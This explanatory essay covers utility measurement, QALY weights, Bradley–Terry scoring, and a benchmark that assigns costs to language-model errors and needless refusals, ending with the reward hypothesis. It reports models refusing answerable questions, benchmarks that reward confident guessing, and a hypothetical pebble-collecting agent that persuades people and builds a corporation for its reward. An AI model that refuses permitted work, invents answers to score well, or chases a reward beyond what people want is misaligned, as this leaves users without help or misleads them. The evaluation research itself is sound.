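# Measuring Value Judgments to Evaluate AI Systems, and Why Some Preferences Resist Quantification

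## What it takes to put a number on a preference

Measuring value means assigning numbers to outcomes according to how good or bad they are for someone, or how strongly someone prefers them. Economists and philosophers have worked on the problem for about a century, and health services have used the results to set budgets. People evaluating AI systems that act on someone's behalf now have a use for this work too, because they would like a figure for the costs, benefits and risks of each action the system could take. Some of those figures are easy to find because they are prices or hours. Others concern attachments and loyalties, and people have long disagreed about whether a number can represent these at all.

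Suppose a household AI agent is clearing a dead man's house for his daughter and finds his wristwatch, which has stopped. A dealer would pay 400 dollars for it. The agent could sell the watch, keep it for her as it is, or send it out for repair and risk losing it. The agent learns from the dealer's offer what the watch is worth to a dealer, but very little about what it is worth to the daughter.

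### Order and distance

The agent could start by asking her to rank the possible outcomes. Suppose she would most like to have the watch running again, then to keep it as it is, stopped, then to sell it for 400 dollars, and least of all to have it go missing with nothing in return. Any four decreasing numbers can represent this ranking, such as 4, 3, 2, 1 or 100, 3, 2, 1. Such a scale is ordinal, meaning that it gives only the order of the options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a finite set of options has an ordinal scale exactly when the person can compare every pair and the comparisons never form a cycle.

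Ordinal numbers are not enough when a choice involves chance. Suppose the agent must choose between selling the watch and flipping a coin, where heads means the watch runs again and tails means it goes missing. If the missing watch scores 0, the sale 1 and the running watch 10, the coin flip averages 5 and beats the sale. If the scores are 0, 9 and 10, the ranking is the same, but the sale beats the coin flip by 9 to 5. To weigh risks, the agent needs a cardinal scale, which gives the size of the gaps between options as well as their order.

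A cardinal scale for a person's preferences has to come from those preferences, because amounts of money do not accurately measure what people want, even when only money is at stake. *Comparing rewards* (LaValle, 2020) describes three offers: 1,000 euros for certain, a coin flip for 2,000, and a two-thirds chance of winning 3,000 with a one-third chance of having to pay 3,000. Each is worth 1,000 euros on average, but few people would treat them as equivalent. An extra thousand euros also matters less to someone who is already rich.

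### Measuring with chances

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, proposed using probability to measure the strength of preferences. Health economists call the procedure a standard gamble. In the watch example, the missing watch counts as 0 and the running watch as 1. The daughter chooses between the stopped watch for certain and a gamble in which the watch runs again with probability *p* and otherwise goes missing. She takes the gamble if *p* is 0.99 and refuses it if *p* is 0.5. We then adjust *p* until the two options seem equally good to her. Suppose that happens at 0.9.

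The gamble's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. She considers the stopped watch exactly as good as this gamble, so the watch's utility is also 0.9. Finding this number didn't require a price. Unlike her ranking, the number also shows that, for her, the step from no watch to a stopped watch is nine times as large as the step from a stopped watch to a running one.

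The agent needs a justification for using that 0.9 in gambles she has never considered. Von Neumann and Morgenstern provided one in 1944 with four conditions (axioms) on a person's preferences.

Completeness means that, given any two options, including gambles, a person either prefers one or values both exactly equally. Transitivity means that if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Someone with circular preferences will swap A for B, then B for C, and then pay a little to swap C for A. She ends up with what she started with, minus the payment, and the cycle can repeat.

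Continuity requires that for any three outcomes, a worst, a middle and a best, some probability makes a gamble between the worst and the best exactly as good as the middle one. This means that nothing is so valuable that no gamble could balance it. Many people object that they would accept no chance of death for 10 dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers that the same people would cross a street to pick up a 10-dollar bill, and crossing a street carries a small chance of death.

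Independence means that a possibility common to two gambles should not affect which one a person prefers. If she would rather send her watch to one repairer than to another, a 10% chance that a burglar has already taken it should not change that preference.

Independence is the axiom that people most famously break. In a version of a puzzle that the French economist Maurice Allais introduced in the early 1950s, one ticket is drawn from a hundred. One option pays $2,400 whichever ticket is drawn. The other pays nothing on one ticket, $2,500 on 33 tickets and $2,400 on the remaining 66. Many people take the sure $2,400. If those 66 tickets instead pay nothing under either option, the choice is between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, and many people switch to the $2,500. The only change is to tickets that pay the same under both options, so the switch violates independence.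 One can keep the axiom by treating the regret of throwing away a sure thing as part of the outcome, but with enough redescription of that kind, almost any pattern of choice will fit the theory.

A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function, an assignment of numbers to outcomes, such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The numbers are unique except for the choice of zero and unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit are two scales for the same temperatures. If the missing watch is set at 20 and the running watch at 70, the stopped watch has to be 65, and every comparison between gambles stays the same. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) proves both the existence and the uniqueness of the function in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks each step. Any doubt about the result must therefore be about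 whether real preferences obey the axioms.

This utility function lacks several things that people would like from one. It places no limits on what the daughter may care about, so someone who preferred the stopped watch to the running one would have a utility function too. The theorem also doesn't require her to have numbers in her head. Arbital's *Utility function* describes utility as a measure of how strongly an agent pursues things relative to one another, not another thing the agent pursues. The numbers also can't be compared between people. If her brother also puts the stopped watch at 0.9, he may still care far less than she does about the whole range from missing to running, and adding their numbers would mean nothing without a further assumption.

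The standard gamble can put numbers on a short list of outcomes with one question per outcome. This method is hard to extend to a whole house, with every object and every way of disposing of it. LaValle (2020), in *Constructing a utility function*, warns that knowing a utility function exists gives no systematic way to build it. In practice, designers work by trial and error, and most write down utilities and costs without checking them against anyone's preferences over gambles.

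### Two repairers

The agent can use the 0.9 to compare two ways of getting the watch repaired. A specialist restorer in another city can certainly fix it, but there is a 5% chance that the parcel never arrives. A jeweller down the road has a 2% chance of mislaying the watch, a 40% chance of fixing it, and a 58% chance of returning it unrepaired. The table gives the expected utility of each option, and of leaving the watch in the drawer, first for the daughter's answer of 0.9 and then for a more cautious answer of 0.98.

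| Action | Goes missing | Comes back stopped | Runs again | Expected utility if stopped watch = 0.90 | Expected utility if stopped watch = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post it to the restorer | 5% | 0% | 95% | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| Take it to the jeweller | 2% | 58% | 40% | 0.922 | 0.968 |
| Leave it in the drawer | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.900 | 0.980 |

For the daughter who answered 0.9, the restorer is the best option despite being the most likely to lose the watch. If she had answered 0.98, the order of the options would be reversed. The change happens at about 0.95, so the agent doesn't need her utility to three decimal places, but it does need to know which side of 0.95 she is on. That may be hard to tell from a conversation about hypothetical gambles. This comparison left out the dealer's 400 dollars. If the agent wanted to include the sale, it could use the same procedure to place it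 on the same scale.

### A unit for health

Health services have applied this kind of measurement to years of life, which most people would hesitate to put a number on. They calculate quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, by multiplying the years a person lives in a state of health by a weight for that state. Full health has a weight of 1, death has a weight of 0, and states that people consider worse than death have negative weights. Ten years at a weight of 0.7 therefore count for more (7 QALYs) than six years at 0.9 (5.4 QALYs).

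The weights come from respondents' choices. In a standard gamble, the respondent compares living in some state of health for certain with a treatment that brings full health with probability *p* and death otherwise. In a time trade-off, the respondent judges how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in that state. An answer of seven years gives a weight of 0.7. Only after the weights are set does a health service consider money, by dividing the cost of a treatment by the QALYs it adds and deciding whether that cost per QALY is worth paying.

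Governments routinely act on numbers assigned to goods that have no market price, such as health, which they measure in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). Copenhagen Economics' *QALY use in selected OECD countries* (2026) lists the United Kingdom as requiring QALYs in submissions, the Netherlands as requiring QALY-based analyses as standard, and Norway, Sweden, Spain and South Korea as recommending or preferring them. Japan uses QALYs to adjust the price premiums of drugs already on its list, and Italy's updated guidelines were to require QALY-based analyses from April 2026. Switzerland has no preferred method.

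Adding up QALYs across patients treats the distance from death to full health as equal in everyone. This assumption does not follow from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, and nobody established it by measurement. It is an ethical choice about whose years count for how much, though it may well be the right way to run a health service.

The weights themselves have drawn the strongest objection. Suppose a year of life with blindness gets a weight of 0.8. A drug that gives ten more years of life then yields 10 QALYs for a sighted patient in full health but 8 for a blind patient, so saving the blind patient's life appears to be worth less. The weight depends partly on who supplies it. Menzel, Dolan and colleagues note in *The role of adaptation to disability and disease in health state valuation* that chronically ill and disabled patients generally rate their lives more highly than people who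 only imagine being in the same condition, and that much of the difference may come from the patients having adapted. Weights taken from people who only imagine the condition leave out that adaptation.

In February 2024 the US House of Representatives passed a bill to ban the use of quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). Robert Kaplan and colleagues argued in an article that a ban could harm the people it was meant to protect. In reply, Doctor and Lakdawalla (2024) called for an alternative measure in *How To Advance The Debate Over QALYs*.

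The best evidence on the other side is from Ma, Neumann and colleagues (2026), in *Do QALY-based CEAs discriminate against disabled patients?*. They worked through five hypothetical scenarios, then examined published cost-effectiveness analyses for conditions such as rheumatoid arthritis, type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease. In 9 of 11 analyses the disabled subgroup did better, with more QALYs gained or a better ratio of cost to benefit. They found no inherent disadvantage, because the result depended on how much a treatment changed quality and length of life. This answers the claim that QALYs always count against disabled patients, since a patient in worse health often has more to gain. But the blind patient still gains fewer QALYs than a patient with a higher quality weight when a treatment adds the same number of years to both lives and improves neither in any other way.

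Mulligan, Baid and colleagues (2026), in *Making Everyone's Preferences Count*, propose changing how the scale treats gains. They draw on prospect theory, a descriptive theory of choice in which people value changes from a reference point, feel losses more than equal gains, and give some probabilities more or less weight than they should. They found both loss aversion and distorted weighting of probabilities in a representative US sample. Their method values a health improvement relative to the person's own starting point, so a patient's adaptation to an illness or disability enters the calculation. Earlier work by the same team, *Risk Preferences Over Health*, estimated that a unit of health is worth three times as much for the seriously ill as for the perfectly healthy. If that is right, the value of a treatment depends on who receives it as well as on how far it moves them up the scale.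 The proposal still produces numbers, but it drops the assumption that a given gain in health has the same value for all patients.

*Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (2025) explores judging health policies by a chosen quantile of welfare across the population, such as the median person's, instead of the sum. This requires only ordinal utilities, but it ignores how far above or below that quantile everyone else falls.

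The studies that produce these weights often describe health with a standard questionnaire, the EQ-5D-5L, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety or depression. For *Experiences administering the EuroQol five-dimension five-level (EQ-5D-5L)* (2026), researchers in Kenya held in-depth interviews with 23 people who had just completed the valuation exercise. Their answers had drawn on what illness would cost the household, on beliefs about death, and on norms about independence and social worth. They also felt that the questionnaire missed vision, speech, social relationships and much of mental health. A gamble can only measure preferences between outcomes as the interviewer describes them. If the agent's question to the daughter mentions only whether the watch runs, and she cares about an engraving on the back that a restorer might polish away, her 0.9 doesn't measure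 what she cares about, however carefully she answered.

### Scores from choices

Gambles are tiring to answer, and much data about preferences comes in a simpler form: somebody saw two things and picked one. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 and Ernst Zermelo had studied in the 1920s, turns such picks into scores. Each item gets a score, and the probability of choosing one item over another depends only on the gap *d* between their scores:

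probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

A gap of zero between the scores means a 50% chance, and a gap of ln 3, about 1.1, means 75%, because 1/(1 + e^(−ln 3)) = 1/(1 + 1/3) = 3/4. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make people's actual choices most probable.

Suppose the daughter goes through the contents of the house in pairs, several times on different days, because the agent has many objects to sort. She picks the watch over the armchair three times in four, and the armchair over the toaster three times in four. The model places each item ln 3 above the next, so the watch is 2 ln 3, or ln 9, above the toaster. It therefore predicts she will pick the watch over the toaster nine times in ten, even if she has never seen that pair. Such predictions reduce the number of pairs she has to compare, and checking them against her actual choices can show where the model is wrong. Chess ratings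 use the same model in different units, as do many of the reward models that developers use to train AI systems on human comparisons.

Bradley–Terry scores look like the utilities from a standard gamble, but they measure how consistently people choose rather than how much risk a person would accept. If someone picks 401 dollars over 400 every time, the fitted gap between the two can grow without limit, although the difference hardly matters. When the choices come from many people, a 75% preference for the watch over the armchair gives the same scores whether everyone wavers or three-quarters firmly want the watch and a quarter firmly want the armchair. And if the daughter's choices run in a circle, with the watch beating the armchair, the armchair beating the photographs and the photographs beating the watch, each three times in four, the best fit gives all three items the same score. The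 model then predicts an even chance for every pair, so the scores don't show the pattern in her choices.

### Three ways to fail

There may be no ranking to measure. The daughter might be unable to say whether giving the watch to her brother would be better than burying it with her father, or whether the two are equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a larger-scale example, whether it is better that two more people learn to read or that two more reach the age of sixty. Economists who define preference as whatever a person chooses avoid this problem, since the person has to choose something. But their definition counts a choice as a preference even when the person had none. Many philosophers hold that rationality does not require an opinion on every pair of options, and decision theorists can represent someone who lacks one with a set of utility functions instead of a single function. Sometimes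 a set is enough to settle the choice. If the daughter can say only that the stopped watch belongs somewhere between 0.85 and 0.93, the restorer still wins at every point in the range. If her range is 0.90 to 0.98, no option wins at every point, and the agent needs some other ground for choosing.

A person may rank two outcomes without having an exchange rate between them. The daughter, for example, might prefer the running watch to the stopped one but refuse any gamble on the repair, however small the chance of losing the watch. The utility of the stopped watch would then have to be less than 1, because she prefers the running watch, but greater than every number below 1, because she refuses the gamble even when success is almost certain. No real number meets both conditions. Her preferences violate continuity and form a lexical ordering, in which one consideration comes first and the others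 only break ties.

Some theorists defend such orderings for catastrophic risks, but the orderings are awkward to act on because nearly everything carries some risk. The drawer could burn, for example, and if keeping the watch safe comes before everything else, the agent should spend whatever it takes to cut the chance of a fire from two in a million to one in a million. The philosopher Orri Stefánsson has objected on related grounds that lexical theories are oversensitive to trivial differences in value. Defenders of these theories have replied, and the dispute is still open.

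The number may also depend on how the question is asked. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019) note in *QALYs without bias?* that standard gambles and time trade-offs typically give different weights for the same state of health. They trace part of the gap to loss aversion and distorted weighting of probabilities, and try to correct for both. Such a correction assumes that the questions distort a stable underlying preference, which may sometimes exist. But if the agent had described the repair to the daughter as a risk of losing her father's watch instead of a chance to hear it tick again, she might have insisted on a 98% chance of success instead of 90%. The agent would send the watch to the restorer based on her first answer but leave it in the drawer based on her second, and it couldn't tell from either interview which answer to believe.

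## Scoring a language model when some errors cost more than others

Companies that test language models, the systems behind chatbots, usually ask a model thousands of questions and count the share it answers correctly, so a wrong drug dose counts the same as a wrong answer about a cocktail. In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to give each mistake its own penalty, then scored 20 models with those penalties. They describe every step from the first judgments to the final score, so readers can tell which numbers they measured and which they chose.

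### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Most tests give a model one point for a correct answer and zero for either a mistake or "I don't know", so a model can only gain by guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They argue that it helps explain why language models keep making up plausible falsehoods, because developers select models and training methods that score well, and guessing raises scores. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gave very little.

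Two OpenAI models' results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, illustrate the problem. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and almost never declined to answer. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. o4-mini is ahead on accuracy. But if a right answer earns a point and a wrong answer loses one, o4-mini averages −0.56 per question and GPT-5-mini averages −0.05. GPT-5-mini did not know less than o4-mini. When both were told always to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

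Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *L* points and declining scores 0, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for 3 and 90% for 9. The evaluator still picks a single penalty for all the questions in a run. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that some errors do more harm than others, since a wrong weight limit for an elevator is worse than an invented meaning for an acronym, and that such harms are difficult to assess. Lei and colleagues tried to assess them.

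### Four outcomes and a threshold

Their benchmark has 15,000 questions. Half come from 17 existing test sets in fields such as medicine, law and programming, and have known answers. A model should refuse the other half, because some necessary information is missing or the question rests on a false premise. A response can have one of these values:

| | Model answers correctly | Model answers wrongly | Model refuses |
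|---|---|---|---|
| Question has an answer | +1 | −*L* | −*C* |
| Question has no proper answer | – | −*L* | +1 |

The penalty for an error, *L*, varies by question, while all questions have the same penalty, *C*, for a needless refusal.

Suppose a model faces a question that has an answer, and its candidate answer is right with probability *p*. Answering has an expected utility of *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*, or (1 + *L*)*p* − *L*. Refusing has a utility of −*C*. Answering is at least as good when (1 + *L*)*p* − *L* ≥ −*C*, which rearranges to

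*p* ≥ (*L* − *C*)/(1 + *L*)

If a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 20 and a refusal loses 2, the model should answer when it is at least 18/21, or 86%, likely to be right. Raising the refusal penalty to 8 points lowers the threshold to 12/21, or 57%. With no penalty for refusing, this is the rule Kalai and colleagues use.

When the penalty for an error is no larger than the penalty for a refusal, the threshold is zero or less, so the model should answer however unlikely it is to be right. Lei and colleagues set the refusal penalty, *C*, at 2, which is also the median error penalty, so this applies to half the questions in the collection. One question describes two drinks, calls both cocktails, and asks what kind of drink they have in common. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash refused to answer and lost 2 points, while a wrong answer would have lost it only 1.07.

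The rule also assumes that the question has an answer, but a model has to judge whether it does. If the probability that an answer exists is *q*, refusing is worth (1 − *q*) − *qC*, and the threshold becomes 1 − *q*(1 + *C*)/(1 + *L*). For a question of median cost that is equally likely to have an answer or not, the threshold is 50%. The model can't be more than 50% likely to be right in that case, so it should answer only if it is sure that it would be right if an answer exists.

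### Judging which mistakes are worse

One could ask judges to rate the harm of each mistake from 1 to 10, but people use such scales differently. Comparisons avoid this problem, but comparing every pair among 15,000 questions would take more than 112 million judgments. Lei and colleagues used best–worst scaling, in which a judge sees a few items and picks the two extremes. Picking the most and least serious of four mistakes orders five of the six pairs, all but the middle two. *Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions* needed 50 such sets to score 50 items, whereas comparing every pair would have taken 1,225 comparisons. *Experimental measurement of preferences in health care using best-worst scaling (BWS)* reports that the method yields fewer ties than ratings and reduces the pull towards socially desirable answers, but that this form of it lacks accuracy and discriminating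 power.

Lei and colleagues used language models as judges. They gave them 18,750 sets of four questions, with each question appearing in five sets on average. They asked the models to suppose that an ordinary adult relies on a definite but wrong answer, and to pick the question where the plausible harm would be greatest and the one where it would be least. Two models judged each set, and if they disagreed, a third judged it as well. If there was still no majority, two more expensive models also judged the set.

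Six of the seven judging models were also among the 20 that Lei and colleagues evaluated. The conflict of interest seems limited, because the judges compared questions and were not given the responses, and none of the three top-scoring models was a judge.

A Bradley–Terry fit then turned the picks into a score *η* for each question, and a formula turned the score into a cost:

*L* = 2 × e^(*η* − median *η*)

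The resulting costs run from 0.07 to 104.7, with a mean of 5.1.

### Order or size

One question asks for the best treatment for a 51-year-old woman with trembling hands, without giving a diagnosis, and has an error cost of 14.56. Another says that two named women approached a man in a bar and asks which of them was a prostitute, and it has an error cost of 4.41. The first cost is 3.3 times the second, so under the Bradley–Terry model judges would pick the medical error as the more serious about 77% of the time.

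This doesn't show that the harm is 3.3 times as great. The formula assumes that the odds of being picked equal the ratio of the harms, and a set of picks can't confirm that. Judges can all prefer 401 dollars to 400, even though the difference is small. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) makes the same objection to the use of Bradley–Terry scores in training language models. In its experiments, the scores were poor predictors of how strong people said their preferences were.

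The exponent in the formula is a further assumption. If we replaced each cost's ratio to the median with its square root, the order of the questions and the median would stay the same, but the largest cost would fall from 104.7 to 14.5. A cost of 20 would become 6.3, and the threshold for answering would drop from 86% to 59%. Lei and colleagues had no measurement that favours their version over this one. How often judges disagree depends on how erratic they are as well as on how far apart the harms are. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), which treats Bradley–Terry as a special case of a broader model, assumes that the amount of noise in the judgments is known.

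Lei and colleagues acknowledge that the unit is an open choice. They set the cost of the median error at twice the value of a correct answer because studies of prospect theory found that people weigh losses of money about twice as heavily as equal gains. I find this a weak reason, since a wrong answer to the median question is not the loss of whatever a right one provides. Tying the unit to the median also makes the cost of each error depend on the other questions in the set. Adding a few thousand questions about poisons would raise the median and lower the cost of every existing error, even though those errors had not changed.

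For the same reason, a mistake with a low penalty isn't necessarily harmless. *Omnivores, Flexitarians, Vegetarians, and Vegans Attach Different Importance to Eleven Motives*, a best–worst survey of 5,111 British adults, warns that a motive that ranks low is only less important than the others on the list.

To check the model judges against people, Lei and colleagues had 25 master's and doctoral students judge sets drawn from 1,500 of the questions, with three students to a set. The rank correlation between the students' ranking and the models' was 0.71, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Both groups could have agreed this much just by putting medical questions above trivia, so the researchers shuffled the models' scores among questions of the same source and type. None of 9,999 shuffles produced a correlation as high as 0.71, so the agreement extends to individual questions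 of the same source and type.

The rank correlation of 0.71 is decent evidence for the order of the costs but no evidence for their sizes, because it depends only on order. Replacing every cost with its square root would also give exactly 0.71. The ratios between costs hold only if the odds of a mistake being picked in the comparisons track its harm.

### What the models scored

To turn utilities into a score, Lei and colleagues rank a model's responses, starting with those it marked as most worth giving. At each possible cut-off, they keep the responses above it, replace the rest with refusals, and calculate the utility. They average these utilities and rescale the result so that 1 is the best any system could do and 0 the worst. In the main comparison they had no confidence figures from the models, so they ranked every answer ahead of every refusal.

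| Model | Answerable questions right | Unanswerable questions refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 91.9% | 0.823 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 60.6% | 90.4% | 0.820 |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 61.0% | 88.0% | 0.757 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 60.5% | 82.1% | 0.748 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% | 0.730 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 61.3% | 78.5% | 0.699 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest accuracy of all 20 models on answerable questions, but Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest score. Sol named a drug for the woman with trembling hands and picked one of the two women in the bar, while Gemini correctly declined to answer both questions. Gemini also declined to answer when evidence counts as hearsay, a question Sol answered with the standard legal definition.

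Most of the contrast comes from the unanswerable half of the questions, so it does not show that Sol makes the more heavily penalized mistakes. On answerable questions, the reported rates imply that Sol was wrong 22% of the time and refused 3%, while Gemini was wrong 16% of the time and refused 23%. If errors by both models carry the benchmark's average penalty of 5.1, Sol is about 0.2 points per question ahead on that half, and Gemini is 1.8 ahead on the unanswerable half. On the same assumption, Sol would have the higher average utility wherever fewer than about 9% of questions were unanswerable. The benchmark's designers chose to make 50% of the questions unanswerable, and few services are likely to have users who ask that many.

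A score of 0.7 is also less impressive than it sounds. The bottom of the scale represents a hypothetical system that gets everything as wrong as possible, with its most heavily penalized errors ranked first, so any system that avoids errors scores far above it. A program that refused all 15,000 questions would gain 1 point on half of them and lose 2 on the other half. Given the mean and median penalties, it would score 0.70 or higher, above GPT-5.6 Luna and two other models.

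Letting models reason at length before answering made them more accurate but less likely to refuse. With the most reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy rose from 61% to 77%, its refusal rate on unanswerable questions fell from 79% to 63%, and its score improved from 0.699 to 0.732. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 also became more accurate (60% to 74%) and refused less often (82% to 58%), but its score dropped from 0.748 to 0.691. The scores of two other models hardly changed.

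### The price of a needless refusal

Lei and colleagues at first score a needless refusal as zero because it does no direct harm. But the user still wants an answer and may turn to a help desk, which can help only a limited number of people. They show that limiting the number of needless refusals is equivalent to subtracting a fixed penalty for each one. Economists call this penalty a shadow price. It is the amount by which the best achievable total would rise if the limit allowed one more needless refusal.

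Suppose a model's answers to five answerable questions have expected utilities of −9, −5, −2, 0.3 and 0.8, and a help desk has room for two people. The model does best to refuse the questions at −9 and −5 and answer the rest. A third place would let it also refuse the question at −2, raising total expected utility by 2, so the shadow price is 2. With three places, a fourth would add nothing, because the remaining answers have positive expected utility.

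This gives *C* a clear meaning but doesn't determine its value. The researchers chose 2 without taking measurements at a help desk. They describe the value as a setting for the evaluator, who has to know how much trouble an unanswered question causes in a particular service. For the household agent, that might be the trouble of phoning the daughter, which is small on most days but large if she is in surgery.

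To test how much the penalty for refusing affects the ranking of models, they rescored the same responses with penalties from 0 to 64. The ranking hardly changed between 0.5 and 4, changed clearly at 8, and changed substantially from 16 on. Gemini 3.5 Flash ranked near the top when refusing carried no penalty and fell as the penalty rose, while GPT-5.6 Sol climbed. An evaluator who is unsure whether the penalty should be 1 or 3 can therefore use the published ranking, but it is unsuitable for a service where an unanswered question delays an urgent decision.

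### Do models weigh the costs?

A model can score well without considering the consequences of its errors. Gemini 3.6 Flash saved more points in fields with larger penalties for errors, but Lei and colleagues infer that each model was about equally ready to refuse whether the penalties were large or small. Gemini's general caution happened to suit the penalties. The instruction in the main comparison told models to answer only if they had enough information and were confident, and it didn't mention penalties.

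The researchers also asked four models to assess the consequences of an error before deciding. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 0.749, up from 0.727 with the plain instruction. The other three did worse than with the plain instruction, and two of them scored barely higher than with no instruction.

Helzner (2026), in *Measuring AI Decision Quality*, suggests a more direct test, which is to raise the penalty for an error and see whether the system declines more cases. Results from such tests are mixed. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 they all still scored worse than the zero a model would get by declining everything. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 and found almost no change in how often models declined. At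 a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is 99% sure, yet the models still answered nearly everything, even on very hard exams.

A model can also abstain more often because of a prompt's wording, without weighing the cost of errors. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested small open models and found that adding one line limiting the reply to an answer or the words "I abstain" raised abstentions from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the confidence required to answer from 50% to 90% should have produced more abstentions, but their rate fell by 0.8 percentage points.

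An evaluator can also ask the model how confident it is and apply the threshold externally, rather than letting the model decide whether to answer. Wang and colleagues did this on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, and every model they tested improved. For penalties of 10 and above, GPT-5-mini's average utility, scaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09, a large gain but still worse than refusing every question. The threshold was right for the penalty, but the score stayed negative because the model's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 58 percentage points on average.

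## Utilities for whole outcomes versus rewards and costs for single steps

An evaluator can score each answer separately when a test consists of separate questions, but an agent clearing a house makes hundreds of choices, many of which matter only because of earlier ones. Throwing away the watch's empty box is harmless if the watch is already gone, but a small loss if the daughter is keeping the watch. An evaluator can give one number to the whole course of events, or give each step a number and add them up. Developers usually add up the numbers for each step when they use reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which an agent tries actions and changes its behaviour to get a higher score.

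Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step. If the hypothesis is right, a designer who fails to express someone's loyalty as rewards just hasn't found the right ones yet.

### Reward, return and discounting

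A reward function gives the agent a number at each step. The return is the sum of those numbers, usually with later ones counting for less:

return = *r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …

The discount factor *γ* lies between 0 and 1. At 0.9, a reward of 100 that is ten steps away counts for about 35, so the agent would prefer an immediate reward of 40. A reward of one point per step forever adds up to 1/(1 − *γ*), which is 10 points at 0.9 and 100 points at 0.99. Without a discount, the sum would be infinite, and the agent couldn't use totals to compare endless courses of action.

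Discounting is also easier to compute than its main alternative, the average reward per step, as Abel and Ho (2026) note in *The syntax and semantics of goals*. A designer may therefore pick a discount factor for convenience and give the agent an impatience that its user doesn't share. With a factor of 0.9 per day, the household agent would take 40 dollars for the dead man's stamps today rather than 100 dollars at an auction in ten days.

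A utility function over histories assigns a single number to each history, which includes everything that happens from start to finish. It needs no discount factor, because someone who dislikes waiting will already have ranked the slower histories lower. It also doesn't require the value of a history to depend on its parts in any particular way.

An agent that maximises expected return treats the return as a utility, so the designer has to build any attitude to risk into the rewards. As Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, such an agent maximises only the average, so if the rewards are dollars, it is indifferent between keeping the daughter's money and gambling it at fair odds. Rewarding the utility of money instead of money would fix this if the agent made only one sale. But suppose it makes two sales of 100 dollars each, and the daughter's utility is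 the square root of the total. The first sale adds 10 and the second adds √200 − √100, or about 4, so the right reward for a sale depends on what the agent has already earned.

### How much one number can do

*Reward is enough* (Silver et al., 2021) proposes that maximising a reward in a rich enough environment would produce most or all of the abilities associated with intelligence. For example, a squirrel that only tries to stay fed has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and bluff other squirrels about the location. A kitchen robot that only tries to keep the kitchen clean has to handle utensils, predict messes from conversation and encourage children to make fewer of them.

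Their best evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go. Earlier researchers had given Go programs separate objectives for openings, tactics and endgames. AlphaZero received a reward of 0 until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, and it learned all those skills together. The same method then worked for chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

Silver and colleagues distinguish this claim, which is about abilities, from the reward hypothesis, which is about goals. But they also say that a reward can represent weighted combinations of goals, trade-offs between short-term and long-term outcomes, and a preference for or against risk. People can supply the reward through a thumbs-up or a survey answer, even when their goal is only "I'll know it when I see it". This is a good reply to the objection that loyalty is too subtle to reward, because someone who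 can recognise loyalty can reward it without a formula.

AlphaZero is an easy case for the hypothesis, though. The rules of Go determine who won, and the reward on the last move is already a utility for the whole game, so nobody had to divide the game's value among its moves. Silver and colleagues also give a less comforting example of a simple reward, in which an agent gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. The agent might learn how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help it and found a pebble-collecting corporation, becoming very capable whether or not anyone wanted the pebbles.

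### Five conditions

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out exactly which goals the hypothesis covers. It treats a goal as a set of preferences over histories and over gambles between them. If those preferences obey the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a utility function over histories exists, and the reward for a step is the utility of the history including that step minus the utility of the history before it. If the utility starts at 0, reaches 0.2 when the agent finds the watch, 0.7 when the watch runs again and 1 when the daughter has it back, the rewards are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, which add up to 1.

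So with unlimited memory the hypothesis needs only the usual axioms. But whoever hands out these rewards has to take account of everything that has happened, and designers normally use a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. For a Markov reward to exist, the preferences have to meet a fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal *γ*-indifference. Take any two futures, *F* and *G*, and put the same step *t* in front of both. Then

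*u*(*t*, *F*) − *u*(*t*, *G*) = *γ*(*t*) × [*u*(*F*) − *u*(*G*)]

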